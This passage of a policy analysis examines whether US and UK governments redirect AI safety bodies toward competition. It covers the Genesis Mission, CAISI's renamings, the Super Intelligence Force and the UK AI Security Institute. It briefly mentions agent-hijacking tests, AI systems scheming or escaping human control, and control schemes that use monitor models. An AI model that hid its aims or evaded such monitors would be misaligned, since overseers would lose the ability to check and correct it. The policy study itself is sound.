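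The Mansfield Amendment is the only one of these cases with a known total number of projects. The services disqualified 434 of about 6,600, or 6.5%. That figure covers one rule, mostly in its first months, and misses any projects whose scientists kept their money by changing the work to suit the sponsor. The true rate of change could be much higher, or lower if most scientists changed only the wording.

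The bias can also run the other way, because some quiet redirections may never have come to light. Without Snowden's leak, the story of Dual_EC_DRBG might have remained a suspicion among cryptographers. Some public laboratories have also moved away from military work. Oak Ridge began as part of the Manhattan Project, making the first samples of plutonium for the bomb's designers, and now does mostly civilian science. Such shifts seldom appear in arguments about redirection because few people complain about them.

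## The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme of AI for science, on 24 November 2025, a year after the US–China commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project for AGI. The mission avoids the selection bias of the historical cases because outsiders can follow it from the start and nobody yet knows how it will end. Its founding purpose was not AI safety, so it cannot drift from safety research, but it bears on the first premise of the redirection argument because it shows what one government chose to fund after declaring that it was in an AI race.

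### What Trump ordered

Trump began his executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), by declaring that "America is in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. He called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". In a companion article, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (White House, 2025), his officials instead gave the Apollo programme as the inspiration. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, invoked both projects, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

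Trump gave Genesis five goals: faster scientific discovery, stronger national security, energy dominance, more productive workers and a better return on public research spending. Unlike the Manhattan Project or Apollo, it has no single test or landing that could mark its completion.

The main system the Energy Department has to build is the American Science and Security Platform, which is meant to connect the department's supercomputers with government datasets, AI models trained for particular sciences, and laboratories where robots carry out experiments. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, described an early version to a House committee in December 2025 (FedScoop, *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*). In that version, a scientist asks a question, and the software books time on a supercomputer, analyses the results, starts an experiment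 and feeds the findings into the next round.

Trump set the deadlines as numbers of days from his signature, which gives these dates:

| Deadline | What the energy secretary had to do |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more securely |
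| 22 July 2026 | Review which laboratories could run AI-directed experiments with robots |
| 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

None of these tasks involves research on AI safety. The word "safety" does not appear in the order, and "alignment" appears only in the sense of matching research to the administration's priorities. Trump did ask for many security measures, including classification, export controls, cybersecurity and vetting of users, but these protect the platform from outsiders and would not reveal whether its AI agents did what their makers intended.

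### Who does the work

Trump gave general leadership of the mission to his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and put the energy secretary in charge of carrying it out. Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, spent more than two decades at IBM before joining the government in September 2025. He manages the Office of Science, which funds much of the country's physics research, and four other offices, including a new one for AI and quantum technology, according to McKenzie (2025) in *FYI science policy briefs*.

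All 17 of the department's national laboratories take part, and Gil told the committee that he met their directors every week. Jamison (2026) explains in *The Genesis Mission* that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, works on classified AI models and data. Civilian and weapons staff also work in joint teams with shared governance and common standards, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet (2026). The head of the NNSA, Brandon Williams, said the department would use AI for everything "from modernizing our nuclear deterrent to safeguarding critical infrastructure", according to Control Design's *Energy Department announces 26 Genesis Mission science and technology challenges*.

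Twenty-four companies and other organisations signed agreements with the department in December 2025. Anthropic supplies AI tools and expertise for work on energy and the life sciences. Nvidia signed a memorandum of understanding, and Oracle's agreement is non-binding. Researchers with Genesis awards get access to the partners' models, so the government has not had to train a competing general model. A wider consortium, which also includes universities and philanthropies, grew from about 40 members in July 2026 to about 70 by November.

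The department published its first list of 26 challenges in February 2026, ranging from commercial fusion power and the electricity grid to digitising old records of nuclear tests. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, sorted the list by purpose, and one of its entries is "deploying more and better nuclear weapons". Other agencies have since joined, and the list has grown to 33.

### Pledges, requests and awards

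Officials and reporters have given figures for Genesis ranging from $159 million to more than $5 billion. These figures refer to different stages of public spending, and only some represent money that a laboratory has received.

| Stage | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged by about 15 federal agencies | Over $5bn | Research awards and other support |
| Pledged by companies | $2.5bn | Computing, access to models and similar services |
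| Requested by the White House for 2027 | $1.2bn | The Energy Department's AI and quantum office |
| Proposed in the Senate's draft for 2027 | About $468m | A ceiling for Genesis work in three offices |
| Awarded in December 2025 | $320m | Data, models and computing, mostly at national laboratories |
| Awarded in October 2026 | $159m | 12 larger research projects |

Kratsios announced the agencies' pledges in July 2026, in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Agencies can pledge only money that Congress has given them or might give them, so some of the $5 billion will probably go to research they would have funded anyway under another name.

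The companies' contribution is even harder to value. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, it includes computing, access to models and tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge). Companies set the price of these services, so they largely decide what their own contributions are worth. In July the department put partners' commitments at just over $800 million. By November the total had roughly tripled, though the two figures may count different things.

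Both chambers of Congress rejected the request for $1.2 billion. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft with the lower ceiling of $467.8 million, about 39% of the request, though the two figures do not cover the same offices. The draft would give the whole department $54.2 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*, so Genesis would get less than 1% of it.

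Congress has not passed a 2027 budget, so the department is running at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reported that in early December negotiators were discussing another stopgap of about three months. That would leave Genesis without its own 2027 budget for about half the financial year. Gil has said he has no bigger priority in his life than Congress.

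Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reported the first $320 million in awards, including $30 million for Argonne National Laboratory. In March 2026 the Department of Energy invited applications for another $293 million. In July it selected 278 projects, of which universities led 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. The largest was a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear power plants faster and run them more cheaply. The department's announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), said that selection did not commit the department to paying.

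The October awards brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the term federal agencies must now use for AI. The 12 larger awards average about $13 million each and fund projects including a digital model of an experimental fusion device, a database for predicting the shapes of RNA molecules, and software to run particle accelerators.

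These sums would not pay for a race to AGI. Anthropic's spending on computing in one quarter of 2026 was nearly twice the agencies' entire $5 billion pledge, and the Senate's figure would cover about four days of that spending. Even if the agencies paid the full pledge in a single year, Genesis would be a sixteenth of the size that Levin and Maas took as the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### Whether other research is paying for it

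Some scientists suspect that Genesis takes money from older research. In a blog post for a company that serves grant applicants, Almeida (2026) claimed that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their budgets would fall by about a third. He wrote that Congress had rejected a proposed 7% cut to the Office of Science and kept its funding roughly steady, but that the department had moved the money to Genesis. A company blog is a weak source for such a specific claim. Gil denied reports of this kind in a November interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

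Both sides could be describing the same events. Suppose the department ended a physicist's grant and gave the money to a neighbouring group that used AI to study the same particles. The physicist would say he or she had lost the grant to Genesis, and Gil could say the money had stayed in physics. One of the October awards, led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pays for AI-assisted calculations in particle physics. Comparing each programme's spending before and after the launch would show how much physics without AI had lost in funding.

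In January 2026 Farren Isaacs, a biologist at Yale, learned that the government was ending a programme whose grant he had hoped to renew, according to Riddle (2026), in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*. He then won Genesis money to design synthetic genomes with AI. Isaacs called himself fortunate, because his laboratory was already developing AI for that purpose. A biologist whose work had no use for AI would have had much less to offer. The Strategic Computing programme also changed AI research in the 1980s by offering new money for different work.

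The administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion in 2027. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) quotes Asad Ramzanali, a science official under President Biden, who welcomed the Genesis awards but worried about this cut. The $4.8 billion reduction would nearly match everything the agencies have pledged to Genesis. Congress has the final say, and the foundation's funding held steady in 2025 and 2026.

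If the reports about physics are right, they support the third premise, that a funder can change a laboratory's goals after founding it. Gil controls both the Office of Science and Genesis, much as Milton Shaw controlled both reactor development and reactor safety, so he would not have needed a new law to redirect the money. But the money would have gone to a mostly civilian programme, so the case would be weak evidence on whether military rivalry drives such changes.

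### What the portfolio contains

The Department of Energy's February 2026 list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, and its current list, *Genesis Mission*, allow a rough count by subject.

| Subject | February 2026 | Current list |
|---|---|---|
| Health, industry, energy and basic science | 18 | 24 |
| Designing and making weapons, and research for it | 5 | 3 |
| Other security work | 3 | 6 |
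| Testing AI models for dangerous uses | 0 | 0 |
| AI safety research | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 33 |

On each list, about seven in ten challenges are civilian. The number of weapons challenges fell, apparently because the department merged several entries, but their scope widened. One new challenge aims to cut the time it takes to design parts of conventional and nuclear weapons from years to months. Under another, AI agents would invent and test ways to purify plutonium and pass only the best options to scientists. The table counts subjects, and a single weapons project could cost more than several basic science projects.

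Two of the security challenges are closely related to AI safety. One would use AI to check whether software does what it should. The department cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software killed patients. This challenge targets old or purchased software that officials cannot inspect, but better methods of proof might one day help people check AI systems too. The other challenge would detect new biological threats and screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would protect against some of the misuse that AI might assist but would not test AI models.

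A few civilian challenges would make AI itself more capable. In February the department justified its data-centre challenge by saying that "winning the AI race" required faster progress on data centres. The microelectronics work includes more efficient chips for AI.

Some safety engineering appears inside the weapons work, as it did at Sandia. The department promises "human-supervised" AI for nuclear weapons production, with weapons professionals responsible for the most consequential judgments. However, the February text of a challenge on nuclear emergencies included "rigorous red-teaming" (deliberate attacks to find faults) and records of human approval, and the current text omits both. It still includes "auditable AI", and it adds semi-autonomous drones. Officials may have shortened the passage without changing the project. Similar edits at a real safety laboratory would be worth tracking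 because they could be the first visible sign of drift.

The five signs give a baseline against which to judge Genesis later:

- The stated purpose still combines energy, science and national security, though health has joined the list.
- The money goes mostly to civilian subjects, as far as a count of topics can show.
- The director answers to the energy secretary, with the president's science adviser in overall charge.
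- Publication is mixed. Trump asked for annual figures on publications, and the department began an open models initiative in August 2026, but it will classify some of its models.
- Success means speed and output. The aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Gil also wants reliable quantum computers by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

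None of the Genesis Mission's targets measures harm avoided. Gil told the House committee that the only way he saw Genesis failing was if "we don't move fast enough". Members had asked about the dangers of AI agents acting without limits and about rivals copying the models. He promised to do a tremendous amount to protect the work, then added that success depended on the country's ability to "execute and run faster". In February he told FedScoop, in *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, that his teams were using powerful AI to attack and defend the platform. This is serious security work, but its purpose is to protect the platform.

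### What a race paid for

The race framing also appears outside the order. In April 2026 Gil warned that the United States must not fall behind China in AI-enabled science. Patrick McCray, a historian of science, compared Trump's letter to his science adviser with President Roosevelt's letter to his adviser, Vannevar Bush, near the end of the Second World War. According to Riddle, McCray concluded that Roosevelt wanted to fight disease and lengthen lives, whereas the present administration puts much more emphasis on getting ahead.

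The programme's contents are closer to Roosevelt's letter than its framing suggests. They include childhood cancer, veterans' health, water supply and the search for new physics. Gil has complained that people describe Genesis as if it were all about AI, when it is "AI for something". Officials may have used the race to win support for research they wanted anyway, as Pentagon project managers could use military phrases under the Mansfield Amendment. They may also believe that rivals compete through drugs and power stations as much as through weapons. Either way, the government declared an AI race but did not respond by building its own frontier lab. This weakens the first premise as a claim about public AI in general. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, because American companies were already spending far more on that than the government had to offer.

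Genesis is more discouraging for advocates of safety research. More than 15 agencies helped write the current list of 33 subjects, and none of the subjects is AI safety. One reason may be that NIST already had an institute for testing AI models. The challenge on biological threats mentions NIST for its work on DNA screening.

### A bill to put safety testing in the same department

On 29 September 2025, eight weeks before Trump launched Genesis, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would add a safety programme to the Energy Department's AI work, giving the department 90 days to set up testing of the most advanced systems. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. A company that released a system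 without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

Under the bill, officials would test AI systems for loss of human control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and scheming, in which a system hides its real aims. They would then propose permanent oversight to Congress, and would have to consider options including nationalising a system that came close to superintelligence. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

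Genesis and the evaluation programme would draw on the same department and probably the same laboratories. The department is a sensible place for the tests because it already has supercomputers, secure buildings and scientists with a detailed knowledge of nuclear weapons. But the evaluators' job would be to find dangers even when that delayed a release, which could conflict with Genesis's need to move quickly. Both programmes would answer to the energy secretary, and the evaluators would judge models made by some of Genesis's partner companies.

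The department inherited its laboratories from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had the same kind of conflict. Hawley and Blumenthal could reduce the conflict by giving the evaluators a separate budget and a head whom the energy secretary could not dismiss.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse. Trump could start Genesis by executive order because it mostly spends money and shares equipment, but requiring companies to submit to tests and fining those that refuse takes an act of Congress.

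## The US AI Safety Institute and its successors

The Commerce Department already has a small unit that tests companies' AI models, as Hawley and Blumenthal want the Energy Department to do. The department founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). These changes are the closest real case of a government rewriting the purpose of a safety body it funds. The unit is only loosely comparable to a frontier laboratory, because it has never trained a model of its own, so officials who wanted to outpace China would have had little to take over.

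### An institute without a law

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, during the first international summit on AI safety, in England. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST, the standards agency that had previously deferred too readily to the NSA over a flawed encryption method. Its first tasks were to write standards for testing the safety and security of models, find ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for new risks.

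Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, became the institute's director in February 2024. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, she said the next month that its vision centered on reducing the risks of models. She also stressed watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can recognize it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings, joined that spring to lead the safety work.

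In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release. By the end of the year its staff and their British counterparts had tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They looked mainly at whether the models could help with biology, cyberattacks and software development, and published the results. The institute had no power to make a company take part or to delay a release.

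The institute was also not established by law. The Biden administration had created it by announcement, and in 2024 committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills that would have established it by statute, but neither passed. A new commerce secretary could therefore change its name and tasks without a vote in Congress. The case is strong evidence for the third premise of the redirection argument, that a funder can change a laboratory's goals, but almost no evidence on the fourth, because the institute had no charter to test.

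### Security agencies join the testing

The institute's move toward national security began under President Biden. In October 2024 he signed a memorandum that told it to test at least two frontier models before their release, to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or behave harmfully without human direction.

On 20 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, the institute set up and chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The other members came from the Department of Defense (including the NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce planned to test models in five areas: nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical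 infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities.

Four of these areas cover dangers that both a safety researcher and a general would want to prevent. Conventional military capability is different, because a country may want its own army to have a model that would be dangerous in a rival's hands. The taskforce could have used tests of this capability to assess threats from rivals or to help its own country's military. But a civilian institute chaired the taskforce, and it needed the security agencies for their classified knowledge of weapons.

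The safety institute's turn toward security therefore began before the Trump administration. Biden's officials took this earlier step, but they added to the institute's work and kept the rest of its agenda.

### What changed in June 2025

Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and Kelly left soon afterwards. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, published in May 2025, reported that the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk. Two unnamed sources told Axios that the administration was about to rename the institute, and one of them had seen a draft press release in which its responsibilities stayed largely the same.

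On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new name for the institute that dropped the word "safety". The Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* page lists his statement under a title that calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The institute's standards had been voluntary, so it is unclear whom they had limited.

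His list of tasks was less of a break than his rhetoric.

| Work | Institute in 2024 | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes, as a main focus |
| Guidelines and methods for testing | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary agreements with AI companies | Yes | Yes |
| Marking AI-generated content | Yes | Not a listed task |
| Assessing rivals' models | Not a listed task | Yes |
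| Work abroad | Shared methods with allied institutes | Opposing "burdensome" foreign rules on American technology |

The reversal in the last row is smaller than it looks, because Kelly's institute had also talked to allies about a level playing field for companies, according to Nextgov. But arguing against other countries' regulation is a trade negotiator's job, and it gives an institute a reason to play down faults in American models.

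The centre's early work supports the case for continuity. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI staff had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Kelly's institute had intended to do this kind of safety testing. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also named CAISI as a partner in proposed research on interpretability and on keeping AI systems under control.

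That same September, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents built on the most secure of the three were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on the American models. Testing whether outsiders can hijack an agent is safety research too. Lutnick, however, presented the findings as a warning against relying on foreign AI, and publishing a rival's flaws does more to drive away its customers than to get the flaws fixed.

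Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece written a month after the renaming, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness "above all". That is a fair reading of the announcement, but it overstates the change in the next few months' work, when staff were still finding faults in American models and getting companies to fix them.

### A year without a settled director

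The centre's more serious troubles came in 2026. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from a single Associated Press article of 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

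The centre's duties were growing at the same time. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government tests frontier models before their public release, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The centre takes part in the testing.

The centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so the public has no official explanation for the halt.

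By October the centre had its third name. According to a summary by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, the news site The Information reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The report did not name the officials, who would answer to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. An unnamed White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions. An unnamed senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, when the new director arrived and left.

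The Associated Press relied on different sources, two former government officials who were also unnamed. They said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two reports agree on the direction of the change, but one describes a planned transfer of staff and the other an informal arrangement. The sources included former officials and current officials on both sides of the dispute, so one faction is unlikely to have invented the whole story. Neither report rests on a published order. An informal reporting line is harder for Congress to examine than a formal one, because no document sets out who may change a finding.

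The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Congress gave the institute up to $10 million in 2024, so funding has barely changed while the cost of leading models has risen sharply. Anthropic spends $10 million on computing in a little over two hours. The largest Genesis project receives twice the centre's budget each year.

Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. If an agent books a flight, for example, older tests check only whether the booking is right, so they miss serious mistakes made along the way. A tester would have to follow each of the agent's steps to see them.

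### The order on "Super Intelligence"

The centre's newest name follows a change in terminology across the federal government. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, the stated reason is that today's leading systems go well beyond what people meant when they coined the older term.

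Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), another law firm's guide, notes that the order changes no statute and puts no duty on companies. For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until late November, to send him a proposed legal definition, which only Congress could enact. On 8 October Trump said on social media that the White House regarded people who still used the old term as "THE ENEMY", though he named no penalty.

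Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'* that researchers already use the phrase for the kind of AI that many of them fear losing control of. In federal documents it now also covers a spam filter, so a reader who sees that an agency "tests super intelligence" learns nothing about how powerful the systems are.

The order also makes it harder to use stated purpose as a sign of drift. NIST's *Super intelligence*, a web page dating from 2017, had its new title by the day after the signing but still describes research, testing, guidelines and standards. If every agency swaps the same words, the swap is no evidence that any one of them has changed course. The centre's new name also puts "innovation" before "standards", which might reflect a priority or just a wish to keep the acronym pronounceable.

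### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes its purpose as ensuring that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" while protecting Americans' interests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which employs the government's AI testers.

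Details of the Force's charter come from a leaked copy. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian retelling of a Politico report, says that three unnamed people confirmed the document. The charter lists the NSA and the health department among the members and names two outside advisers, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until March. The Force has 120 days, after which Wiles can extend it or pass its functions to another agency.

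Within that time the Force must report to Trump on the risks of AI, including cybersecurity, threats to civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the period began when the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, so the deadline is 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would make it 1 February.

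At that first meeting, the members commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, on which Sacks also sits. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Of these, model control is closest to safety research. The members also agreed to develop ways for companies to warn the government early about hacks and other failures. They did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

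MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports a television interview in which Kupor said the government wanted to "continue to win" and to do so responsibly. He added that it would not simply wait for companies to say they had done their safety work. CAISI is the obvious body to check that work. Whether it gets the job may depend on Wiles, who could give it the task force's functions in February or leave them with an intelligence or defence agency.

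### What the five signs indicate

The clearest change is that CAISI has stopped publishing its test results. The institute published its tests of Claude and o1 in 2024, and CAISI published its results on DeepSeek in 2025. The need to keep dangerous instructions secret does not explain the halt, because these reports described risks without including such instructions, and later reports could have done the same.

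If the unnamed officials are right, the reporting line has also changed. It used to run from the director through the head of NIST to the commerce secretary. The change would bring the centre closer to the president but not to the intelligence chief, since Kratsios is responsible for science and Cairncross for cybersecurity. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan technical experts. Other critics feared that officials might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry.

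Lutnick's 2025 rewrite of the unit's stated purpose matters more than its 2026 name change, because he changed its tasks as well as the wording. The only public budget figure is the $10 million total, which is not broken down into safety research and other work. With a flat budget and more duties, the unit has less money for each.

How the centre measures success is harder to judge. In 2025 it could point to flaws it had got fixed at OpenAI, which is a measure of safety, and to evidence that American models beat Chinese ones, which is a measure of rivalry. A director could have emphasised either. Since then the centre has had no lasting director, and without reports outsiders can't see what its staff count as a success.

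On balance, the institute has drifted from its founding purpose, but it has not moved into building stronger AI for the state. It lost its work on AI-generated content and began assessing rivals, while keeping the weapons and cyber tests that security officials also wanted. The first section described this narrowing as more likely than open conversion. The changes of 2025 have lasted long enough to count as drift, and they are also redirection because Lutnick made them deliberately. The halt in publication may be temporary.

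### Why it happened

On the redirection argument, the cause was a race with China. Race language is common around the centre. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government's site for its AI policy, opens by declaring that the country is in a race it intends to win. The centre's new task of assessing rivals' models fits this explanation well, but its neglect in 2026 does not. A government that saw the centre as a tool for beating China would have had reason to give it more than $10 million and to keep a director in place. Because the tests were voluntary, a government that saw it as a constraint on American companies had little to fear from them.

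Deference to industry would explain Lutnick's promise to innovators and the task of fighting foreign regulation. It would also fit the accord of 29 September, in which six companies voluntarily agreed to adopt internal controls and outside audits. Trump called this "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will monitor compliance. In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies also hire their own evaluators. However, OpenAI, one of the companies being tested, wanted the centre to have more money, so a wish to please OpenAI cannot explain why the centre was left short of funds. OpenAI may have preferred a friendly federal tester to strict laws, and other companies and investors may have wanted something different.

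The Trump administration's dislike of Biden's project explains the timing of the 2025 name change. Trump had revoked Biden's order, and the word "safety" had become associated with it. However, a month before the change, Axios's sources reported a new name that still included the word, which complicates this explanation. Dislike of Biden's project also cannot explain what followed in 2026, because by then the centre had a name that Lutnick had chosen, and the director fired in April was the administration's own choice.

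A bureaucratic conflict between the Commerce Department and the White House fits the events of 2026 best. If The Information's sources are right, both helped run the centre from about April, and a director who answers to two offices is easy to dismiss and hard to replace. The conflict may also explain the centre's silence, since staff unsure whose approval they need are likely to publish nothing, though this is a guess. The evidence for the conflict comes from unnamed officials in the two offices, each of whom had reason to blame the other side or to present their own as cooperative.

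These explanations can all be partly true. Politics and industry probably did the most to change the institute's purpose in 2025, while the AI race provided the language for the change and the new task of assessing rivals. Rivalry within the government probably did most of the damage in 2026. If so, the case is better evidence that officials can redirect a safety body than that they do so to win a race. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and Michael on the Force frames model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy, and that this framing overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

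### What closeness to the White House could bring

According to the Associated Press, supporters of the centre's move toward the White House argue that it could give the testers more prominence and perhaps more funding. Their argument has some merit. NIST has many other duties, and a finding about a dangerous model might sit there for weeks before anyone with power read it, whereas Kratsios and Cairncross could take it to the president in a day. They could also help end the dispute over who runs the centre, which has harmed it more than any open hostility to safety.

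The gain would depend on what the White House wants the tests for. A company told privately about a flaw can still fix it, so the centre could do useful safety work without publishing anything. But universities and other governments could not check the work, and Congress would have to rely on the White House's account of it. Prominence would also tie the centre's budget to one office's interest in the subject, which can change quickly. The Associated Press links Trump's September policy changes to the public resignation of one Anthropic engineer.

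## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK and the US announced AI safety institutes at the same summit in November 2023, and both later dropped "safety" from the name. But the UK institute still publishes its findings and funds alignment research, and its budget has grown. Comparing the two helps show whether a change in language reflects a change in the work.

### The announcement of February 2025

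Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess the risks of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, and work more closely with the intelligence agencies' cyber security experts. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

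Kyle gave two reasons for the new name. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that it better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. His other reason was economic. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised growth from AI, but he argued for the institute on the grounds that none of it was possible without reducing the risks. Diplomacy may have been a third reason, since Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris three days before the speech.

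Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", although he had just added one subject and removed another. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* was deeply concerned about the loss of work on bias. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, objected to the defence partnership in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) and took it as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. But the announcement and the institute's published work since then discuss only assessing risks.

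### The research before and after

The government's 2023 founding plan listed four subjects for testing: capabilities with both civilian and military uses, effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of human control. Effects on society included bias, manipulation and persuasion. This list can be compared with the research agenda the institute published in May 2025, three months after it was renamed.

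| Subject | Before February 2025 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control and autonomous AI | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | Dropped |
| Criminal misuse | No separate team | New team with the Home Office |
| Alignment and control | A small part of the work | Larger, with a fund for outside researchers |

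Control research looks for ways to stop an AI system from doing harm even if its makers have failed to align it, for example by having a second system monitor it. Ministers who wanted only help against criminals and spies would have little reason to fund it. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute was studying loss of control and that many experts took the possibility seriously (answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

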